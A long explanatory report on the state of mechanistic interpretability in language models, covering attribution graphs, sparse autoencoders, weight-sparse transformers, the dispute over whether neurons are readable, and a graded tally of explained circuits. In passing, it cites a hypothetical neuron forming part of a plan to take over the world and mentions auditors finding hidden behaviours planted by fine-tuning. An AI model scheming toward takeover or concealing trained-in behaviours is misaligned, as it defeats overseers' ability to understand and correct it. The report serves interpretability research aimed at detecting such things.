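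Researchers have started using open models to test how general the result is. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it handles line breaks. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of the analysis on open models, including Llama-3.1 8B, and disputes part of Anthropic's account.

### Circuit tracing on a known circuit

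*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested circuit tracing on GPT-2 Small's greater-than task, for which researchers already had an explanation. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, about 79 of them active on an average token, and reported 59% token accuracy. They then built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

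The graph led from the token "11" through late layers to the answer, much as Hanna and colleagues had found. Many of the influential features were relevant to the task. One in layer 8 was active just before the larger years in lists of dates, including a date in Roman numerals. Goodfire also found features that distinguish odd from even numbers, which the task doesn't require.

The details differed from the earlier account. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues studied promote different years depending on the start year, whereas the layer 8 feature promotes years above about 12 whatever the start year is. It would therefore raise the logit of 62 even after 1790. Another feature was active only for start years from 06 to 14 and promoted endings from about 10 to 30. Goodfire selected the features with a single prompt, which probably explains why they are so closely tied to the number 11. A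 set of such features, each covering a small range, could implement greater-than, but the graph for one start year would show only a few of them.

The replication supports the claim that circuit tracing finds relevant parts without a researcher specifying them in advance. It also shows that two reasonable ways of dividing up the same computation can give quite different pieces. Researchers disagree about whether learned features are the right units, and they can also trace circuits through raw neurons.

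Other groups can now use the method without building it themselves. Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library written by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski that computes attribution graphs for models that already have transcoders, displays them, and lets users change features to test hypotheses. The website Neuronpedia hosts graphs made with the library. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have published further replications and extensions.

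### Why attention remains unexplained

Freezing the attention patterns simplifies the graph but removes the explanation of why each head attends where it does. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", and Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the heads attended to it because it followed "Aunt". This is the central step of the induction circuit, which researchers had already explained in 2021.

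The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. When Haiku correctly chose option B for the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to features on the text after the letter B but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three features that mark correct answers, and interventions confirmed that they matter, but how they direct attention is still partly conjecture. Lieberum and colleagues' patching experiments in Chinchilla had addressed this kind of question, so the newer method hasn't made patching obsolete.

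Attention is hard to add to the graphs because an attention score depends on two positions at once. If the stream at position $i$ is a sum of feature vectors $a_s d_s$, and the stream at position $j$ a sum of $b_t d_t$, then

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_s \sum_t a_s b_t \,(W_Q d_s) \cdot (W_K d_t),$$

ignoring errors and other terms. Each pair of features contributes to the score. With 235 active features at each position, there could be about 55,000 pairs for a single head and a single pair of positions. Several heads may also share the work, in which case explaining each one separately could be misleading.

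The line-breaking study shows that such an analysis can succeed. Gurnee and colleagues calculated which pairs of features contributed most to the attention from the end of one line to the previous line break. The top pair combined a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters with one for a count of 35 to 50 characters so far in the current line. This led them to the boundary heads, but they still had to work out the geometry themselves, even for this one task.

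### Reasoning that runs over thousands of tokens

Each attribution graph explains how the model produced one token from all the text before it. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and the network runs separately for each of those tokens, with everything written so far as input.

Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens about a proof and then answers "No". The graph for "No" might lead back to a late sentence where the model wrote that the proof fails. To learn why the model wrote that sentence, a researcher would need graphs for its tokens, and those would lead to earlier sentences that need graphs too. If each graph had 55 nodes, like the pruned acronym graph, the full set would have 275,000 nodes. Real graphs would be larger, because they grow with the length of the text.

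Even a complete set of graphs would not automatically show how the reasoning fits together. Lindsey and colleagues computed a separate graph for the word "like" in the couplet and found that the "rabbit" features influenced it. They could guess where to look because the line was short and had an obvious goal. In a long piece of reasoning, a decision might affect a few words thousands of tokens later, and nobody would know in advance which tokens to compare.

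A researcher could instead read the written reasoning and use graphs only for the steps that look important. This would save a lot of work, but it relies on the text to show which steps those are. Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school, but the graph for the answer showed the two parallel paths. That explanation came after the answer, so it doesn't prove that reasoning written beforehand is equally unreliable. However, Lindsey and colleagues also report cases in which the model's written reasoning did not match the computation that produced its answer.

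## Neurons, learned features or sparse weights as the units of a circuit

A reader can follow a circuit only if someone can state what each part does. Wang and colleagues could describe the attention heads in their circuit because they studied them on one narrow family of sentences. In a larger model, a circuit may have hundreds of parts, and if each part responds to several unrelated things, knowing that one affects another explains very little. Since 2023, many researchers have dealt with this by training a second network to express the model's activations as learned features. OpenAI has instead trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that few parts can interact. Other researchers argue that ordinary neurons are already interpretable enough.

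### Sparse autoencoders and the error they leave

A sparse autoencoder takes one activation vector $x$, such as the residual stream at one position, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions. It first computes a much longer list of numbers $h$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} h + b,$$

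where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k h_k,$$

so the network has to rebuild $x$ accurately while keeping most of $h$ at zero. *Methodological disaster zone*, on Stanford University's website, describes each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ as a candidate feature direction, with $h$ giving which features are active and how strongly. If $x$ were 3 times a "Python code" direction plus 2 times a "loop" direction, an ideal autoencoder would put 3 and 2 in two places in $h$ and zero everywhere else. A transcoder uses the same trick to imitate what a layer computes, whereas an autoencoder only redescribes the activations at one point.

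Early results for learned features were encouraging. For *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model and had a person rate how well they could explain the model's neurons and the autoencoder's features, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, because the rater could form no hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12.

An autoencoder never rebuilds the activation vector exactly, and the usual way of reporting the error makes it look small. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 10 when a researcher zeroes the activations, and is 2.4 when the autoencoder's output replaces them. The autoencoder has recovered (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2.0) = 95% of the loss. But the last few tenths of loss are the hardest to remove in training. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the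 time into the residual stream typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Nanda replied that this seemed true, but that it is difficult to convert the loss to compute because the right scaling curve is hard to find. A circuit also needs autoencoders at several layers, which could reduce the model's performance further.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, tested whether the features were useful in practice and published negative results in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training examples. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. A classifier that used about 20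 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority, though it did not call the method useless. Simple baselines have also beaten sparse autoencoders on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model and steering its output.

However, a probe needs labelled examples of a property the researcher already knows to look for. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it could still be the better tool for finding out which properties a model represents, which someone tracing a new circuit often doesn't know. Some researchers had only ever treated autoencoders as a way to group activations into clusters loosely linked to the model's mechanisms, so they had less reason to change their minds.

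Sparse autoencoders can find describable features without finding anything the model computes with. When researchers trained them on transformers with random weights, which have no learned circuits, the scores were similar to those for trained models, both for reconstruction and for how well a language model could describe the features. A random network's activations still depend on the text, so the features can reflect patterns in the text. Interventions are much better evidence that a model uses a feature. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for California ones, the model named Sacramento, which would be very unlikely if the features only reflected patterns in the text.

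### Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, released in November 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to very few places, so there are few connections to trace.

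"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" compares circuit sizes on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, it searches for the smallest set of parts that keeps the loss below a fixed target when all other parts are set to their average values. The circuits in the weight-sparse models are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss on code.

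One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. This describes the complete algorithm down to individual neurons, including why the head attends to the opening mark.

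A weight-sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same ability, and OpenAI found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Developers are therefore unlikely to build frontier models this way.

The researchers therefore tried to link sparse models to ordinary ones by training "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer. A researcher can then alter a readable part of the sparse model, translate the change, and check whether the ordinary model's behaviour changes as expected. Early experiments on simple tasks worked. But two networks can have matching activations and still compute them differently, so a bridge has much the same weakness as the replacement models used for attribution graphs.

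### Circuits made of raw neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons between features and neurons were unfair to neurons. Each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which write a vector of 4,096 numbers to the residual stream. Earlier studies had compared learned features with those 4,096 numbers instead of with the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations and found circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that this is because the layer's non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons than with individual numbers in the output.

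The rest of the improvement came from a better way to estimate each neuron's effect. In Llama and most recent models, a neuron has two sets of input weights, $g$ and $u$, and its activation is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed vector to the residual stream. An ordinary gradient handles the curve in SiLU badly. At $z = 2$, for example, its slope is 1.09, and slope times input gives 2.18, although the function's value is only 1.76. The method Arora and colleagues use, called RelP, treats $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ as a constant, so the slope becomes 0.88 and the product is exactly 1.76. RelP also freezes the attention weights and the rescaling of the stream, and halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply. As a result, the estimated contributions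 add up correctly from layer to layer. It needs one backward pass, where the integrated gradients in their experiments needed ten.

The circuits were tested on subject–verb agreement, with 300 pairs of sentences used to find the neurons and 40 others to check them. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. Results from two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

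Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by altering those neurons' activations. This reproduces one of the best-known results from Anthropic's transcoders without training a second network or introducing reconstruction error.

The 200 neurons in the agreement circuit account for the model's choice between "is" and "are", but not for why it predicts a verb. The test measures only the difference between the logits of a singular and a plural verb, while the neurons outside the circuit are held at their average activations. The attention heads keep running, and the neuron circuit doesn't explain them. A circuit could also be small and still consist of neurons that nobody can describe.

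### Goodfire's case that neurons are readable

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire claims in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that people can describe most neurons. His earlier work had helped to establish the opposite view. He co-wrote a 2020 paper that presented polysemantic neurons in an image model, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI which found that only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL were interpretable.

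A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two signs separately, as "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. For GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) puts his new estimate at about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

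Cammarata thinks most neurons that appear to mix unrelated things developed through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron picks up cases related to ones it already covers as the model trains. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many small MLPs and a router that sends each token to a few of them. To check how many neurons matter at once, Tigges and colleagues first ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert activations on every forward pass, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

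They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each, which another model used in three tests:

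- **Detection.** It judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and could tell such passages from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** It predicted the neuron's activation token by token. Where the neuron is strongly active, these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.
- **Writing new text.** It wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

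Random text is an easy contrast because even a rough description such as "American geography" would rule out most of it. The simulation test is harder and more relevant to circuits because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also include random directions as baselines, a kind of control that the results from random networks show is needed.

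### What counts as one job

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata says this in a footnote on the Qwen3-32B figure and warns against relying on any single score. One of his examples is a neuron that responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone could reasonably count several topics for this neuron by including the weaker activations, but would see only one in the strongest.

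Nanda thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

The most famous polysemantic neuron shows how people might settle a disagreement like this. The neuron, in the 2014 image model InceptionV1, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes that it detects a V shape. This description leads to new predictions, and the neuron does respond to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train but not to a snail's shell. But Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that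 the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

The "iy" neuron is a weaker case. Its inputs are linked in a chain, with no single property common to all of them, so "one job" there means only that each use grew out of another. A researcher who looks for a connection after seeing the examples will often find one, and sometimes it is real. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata on a neuron that fired on "pr", on some encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words. Testing the description on new text is the only way to tell a real connection from a contrived one.

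A neuron can also respond to unrelated inputs but contribute the same thing to the output for each. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe one in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. For someone drawing a circuit, the neuron's contribution on a given prompt is usually what matters. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

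Their result also matters because it comes from outside Goodfire, which has a financial interest in the claim that models are readable. Goodfire sells interpretability products, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Shone and Dunlap did their work at Anthropic, and Arora and colleagues are at Transluce and Stanford University. But neither group tested the 90% figure.

Some independent work disagrees. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept are consistently polysemantic. It also found that different concepts tend to activate a neuron at different strengths, with little overlap. That could explain part of the disagreement, because researchers who study only the strongest activations would mostly see one of those concepts. Other researchers have split neurons in Llama and Gemma models into several directions, each tied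 to its own set of words. Ablating one of these directions selectively removed either the neuron's response to one kind of input or its promotion of one concept. A neuron that can be split this cleanly is interpretable, but it may not be the smallest useful unit.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

The 1.7% from 2023 and the new figures measure different things, although news coverage compared them directly. The 2023 project counted a neuron as interpretable if a language model could use a written explanation of it to predict its activations with a score above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half the variation. The new audits estimate how many neurons or poles have one main function. A neuron could easily meet the new standard but not the 2023 one, because an explanation such as "fires on words about ships" may describe its function correctly and still predict its exact activations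 badly.

The models also differ, since GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and Qwen3-32B is far larger and more recent. Comparing results within GPT-2 XL, where the figure rises from 1.7% to about 70%, removes that difference, but the standard still changes. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about 4 percentage points, so the definition adds much more uncertainty than the sample. thezvi makes the same point about the jump from 1.7% to 90%, though he considers the work an important advance.

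The texts used also limit what anyone can see. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour, so an explanation should be judged on unusual inputs. The author suggests inputs such as patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training, and proposes testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A neuron described as detecting righteous satisfaction over a bargain might do something different on scrambled text, where Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder failed.

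### How many neurons a prediction needs

Goodfire's pruning result comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each, it found how many neurons the model has to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

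| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The 92.2% in Goodfire's paper also excludes a shared expert that processes every token. In each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and did not prune the shared expert. inneratom-ai finds that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when the shared expert is counted. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping the top 12% is enough to reach the same loss.

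The routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed very selective when inneratom-ai looked only at the tokens the router sent to them. They seemed almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the same tokens instead, which suggests that much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the routing depends much less on the token's identity.

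The figure of 286,000 neurons per token is compatible with the 200 that Arora and colleagues found, because the two studies used different tests. The 200 neurons are enough for the model to choose between two verb forms while all the others stay at their averages. The 286,000 are needed to preserve nearly all of the model's predictions when the others are set to zero. The smaller number is relevant to cataloguing narrow behaviours, but the larger one is closer to the size of the job of reverse engineering a whole model, and it has so far grown with model size.

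### The dispute over superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) observed that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to correspond to clean features, and proposed superposition as the reason. If that is right, features share a neuron more or less arbitrarily, and there is little point in looking for a common theme among them.

Cammarata argues that a shortage of neurons was not what made unrelated features share them in InceptionV1. He retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage were the cause, neurons in the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated features the most. Instead, those versions had broader neurons,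 such as one for cars in general where a larger version had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

Cammarata also withdraws the original example of superposition in a trained network, which he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons, and they thought this stored it for later neurons to read. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of the same shape.

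If other researchers can reproduce the InceptionV1 results, they are strong evidence against superposition as the main cause of messy neurons in that model. They are much weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also stresses that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

Conversely, each neuron could represent a single feature while the residual stream is in superposition. A single layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons but writes to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so the neurons' output directions have to overlap. If nearly every neuron has a distinct function, as Cammarata believes, then the stream has to carry more features than it has dimensions. This would help explain why Arora and colleagues got circuits 100 times larger when they used a layer's output instead of its neurons. Researchers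 who study the stream directly, as many users of autoencoders do, would still need a way to separate the features mixed there.

### From readable neurons to an explained circuit

Accurate one-line descriptions of every neuron in a model would help most with labelling, which takes people a great deal of time in Anthropic's attribution graphs. They would also give researchers a fixed set of parts that doesn't depend on how someone trained a second network, so two groups studying the same model could compare their circuits directly.

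Researchers would still have to find out which neurons matter for a behaviour and how their effects combine. Nikankin and colleagues got unusually far in identifying the important neurons for arithmetic, but their rules for individual neurons did not explain the model's mistakes. In the greater-than circuit, the comparison appeared only when many neurons acted together.

Facts seem to be stored in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so a person can interpret them individually even though no single neuron holds the fact.

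Nanda's objection about completeness is that such combinations could hide part of a neuron's role. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron that detects pointed objects could also be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with one that represents socks. This is deliberately absurd, but no description based on the neuron's usual activity would rule it out.

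Cammarata replies that explanations constrain one another, like the answers in a crossword. Once researchers know what most of a neuron's neighbours do, few explanations of that neuron will fit. He suggests that understanding the whole network may therefore be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most, though he calls the strongest version of this idea highly speculative. The idea would be more convincing if someone used a map of neurons to predict a failure nobody had seen before.

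Neurons may be useful well before that, for tasks that don't require a circuit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much the same disadvantage that DeepMind found for autoencoders. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had added.

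For circuits, the largest omission in describing only neurons is attention. A neuron works at one position in the text, and everything it receives from other positions comes through attention heads. Elhage and colleagues found the induction circuit in a model with no MLP neurons, so even perfect descriptions of neurons would not have revealed it.

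## How many circuits are understood, by looser and stricter standards

Whatever units researchers use, the number of circuits they understand depends on what counts as understanding one. The count here uses four standards, each of which includes the one before:

1. Researchers have located the circuit's parts by intervening in the model, for example by patching or ablation.
2. They have given each part a role, alone or as a member of a group, and tested that role.
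3. The account holds on inputs beyond the template that suggested it.
4. The account has survived replication by another group, or an attempt to refute it.

The grades and totals below are this report's own judgements, as of late 2026. They cover the circuits described in earlier sections and several more from surveys and recent papers, so the totals are incomplete. Surveys are also incomplete. For example, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) list seven circuits in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* and note that others exist.

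Each behaviour counts once, even if researchers have found a circuit for it in several models. The count leaves out vision models because the question is about language. It also leaves out networks trained on a single algorithmic task, such as modular addition, because their mechanisms are much easier to isolate and anyone could raise the total by training and explaining another one. Toy models trained on ordinary text or code do count, because their parts have to serve many predictions at once.

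### Other published circuits

GPT-2 Small can continue "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" with "WVZ", one letter at a time. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) traced this to eight attention heads, using 800 noun combinations rare enough that the model is unlikely to have memorised them. Four "letter mover" heads attend to the capital letter of the next word and copy it. The other four carry information about the previous word. When the researchers kept these eight heads and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, the model did slightly better than it did intact.

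The letter movers need information about which word comes first. Tokens near the start of the text have few others to attend to, so heads tend to put more attention from them on the start-of-text token, and the amount indicates the position. García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped these amounts, along with the ordinary position vectors, between the first and third words. The model then tended to predict the third word's letter first, and most of the change came from the attention amounts. Five of the eight heads, one of them a name mover, also belong to the indirect object circuit.

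Successor heads promote the next item in a series. Gould, Ong and colleagues found them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters (*Successor Heads*, 2023). The circuit is very short. The first MLP layer processes the token's vector, and the head turns the result into a higher logit for the next item.

In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues found ten features that record an item's place in its series, modulo 10. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32", "February" and "second". When they subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head favoured "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They did not work for days or letters. The ten features also don't explain why the head favours numbers larger than the right one.

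They then tested the head on 128 random passages from the Pile, a large collection of text. Succession accounted for 38% of the head's total reduction in loss. Much of the rest came from other tasks, such as predicting acronyms, so an explanation of succession covers only part of what the head does.

To illustrate entity binding, suppose a text says that Ann loves pie and Tim loves jam, then asks what Tim loves. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), the prevailing view is that models use position, retrieving the second food because Tim is in the second pair. The paper also proposes a lexical mechanism, which returns the food in the pair that contains "Tim", and a reflexive one, which retrieves "jam" through a pointer that originates from "jam" itself. The lexical mechanism can't answer "Who loves jam?", because the model processes "Tim" before it reads "jam".

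*Mixing Mechanisms* looks at how the positional mechanism fails as a text mentions more pairs. This failure is consistent with the poor transfer between list positions that Rai, Geva and Yao found. An account based on position alone is probably incomplete.

Belief tracking builds on binding. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied simple stories about what characters believe. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. They propose that the model labels the characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance. To answer, it uses the labels for Carla and the cup to find the label of the matching drink, "second drink", then uses that label to fetch the word "coffee".

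To test this, they wrote a second story that reverses the order and changes the drinks, so that the right answer is "tea", the first drink. They then copied the activations at the last token from that story into a run on the original. In Llama-3-70B, copying from layers after 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so those layers already held the word itself. Copying from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story. Although "beer" is wrong for both stories, the model should say it if those layers hold only the label "first drink". This prediction is surprising enough that its success is strong evidence for the account. It held consistently over 80 stories that the model had answered correctly.

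Prakash and colleagues also report results for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model of known size in which anyone has tested a mechanism described here. They located the information by token and layer, in small subspaces of the residual stream, which is less detailed than identifying individual heads and the role of each.

Factual recall has attracted several research groups. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, combine their findings into one sequence for prompts such as "LeBron James plays the sport of":

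1. Early heads gather the parts of the name at its last token.
2. MLP layers at that token add information about the person, including his sport.
3. Other early heads carry the relation, "plays the sport of", to the end of the prompt.
4. Later heads retrieve "basketball" from the name's position.

In the last step, the model seems to add up partial answers. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) found that some attention heads promote facts about the subject, even facts the question doesn't ask for. Others promote answers of the right type regardless of the subject. A third group uses both kinds of information, and the right answer gets support from all three. The broad outline also seems to hold in Mamba, an architecture without attention. However, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that locating a fact doesn't always help researchers edit it.

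The survey by Rai and colleagues lists a hand-labelled circuit for subject–verb agreement that Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M. This circuit recovers only about a fifth of the behaviour. Arora and colleagues' neuron circuit in Llama 3.1 8B recovers nearly all of it, but lacks a tested role for each neuron.

The same survey lists a circuit of 21 heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 Small that leads the model to choose pronouns that fit stereotypes about professions.

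### The count

The percentages in the table come from different measures, so readers can't use them to rank the circuits. A dash means the main evidence is of another kind, such as changing a stored value and checking the answer. Where the grade is a range, the lower number is for the stricter standard, which requires a tested role for every part and evidence about the specific account. The higher number is for the looser standard, which accepts roles for the main parts or stages and counts replication of the general algorithm in another model.

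| Behaviour | Model | Size | Share recovered | Highest standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Attention-only toy model | 2 layers | – | 4 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | 117M | 89.5% | 3–4 |
| Copy suppression (one head) | GPT-2 Small | 117M | 77% | 3–4 |
| Next item in a series (one head) | Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | – | 3–4 |
| Line breaking | Claude 3.5 Haiku | not public | – | 3–4 |
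| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 117M | 87% | 2–4 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 117M | about 100% | 2–3 |
| Belief tracking | Llama-3-70B | 70B | – | 2–3 |
| Colored Objects | GPT-2 Medium | about 350M | – | 2 |
| Closing quotation marks | Weight-sparse toy model | small | – | 2 |
| Factual recall | Several | various | – | 1–4 |
| Docstring arguments | Attention-only toy model | 4 layers | 64% | 1–2 |
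| Arithmetic | Llama3-8B | 8B | 96% | 1–2 |
| Multiple-choice letters | Chinchilla | 70B | 80% | 1–2 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | nearly 100% | 1–2 |
| Entity binding | Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 60% | 1–2 |
| True-or-false expressions | CodeLlama-13B | 13B | 97% | 1 |
| Gendered pronouns | GPT-2 Small | 117M | – | 1 |

Adding up the rows gives these totals:

| Standard | Strict count | Generous count |
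|---|---|---|
| 1. Parts located | 18 | more than 40 |
| 2. Roles tested | 10 | 16 |
| 3. Holds beyond the template | 5 | 9 |
| 4. Survived replication or refutation | 1 | 7 |

The generous count for the first standard is higher than the number of rows because it includes circuits that nobody has explained. In weight-sparse transformers, OpenAI found circuits for 19 tasks besides closing quotation marks. Automated searches in ordinary models add at least four, for naming a capital's country, naming a category, Countdown and semantic infilling. Together with the rows, these make 41. A program could produce many more by running on new sets of prompts, so the total depends more on how many searches people have run than on how much they understand.

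### Cases that move the totals

Under the second standard, researchers disagree about how much of a circuit can remain unexplained. In Llama3-8B's arithmetic circuit, Rai and colleagues list six attention heads each for addition, subtraction and division, and 20 for multiplication, along with all the MLP layers. Simple rules describe most of the important neurons, but researchers still dispute the algorithm for addition. In Chinchilla, the important MLP layers have no stated role. The heads in the docstring circuit have plausible roles, but the connections the explanation implies between them can't do the task by themselves.

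Acronyms and belief tracking are borderline cases under the third standard. García-Carrasco and colleagues got the same results with made-up words, but they didn't change the sentence around the words. Prakash and colleagues report that their mechanism also appears on BigToM, an existing dataset. That is a better test of generality, though BigToM still consists of short stories with questions about what a character believes.

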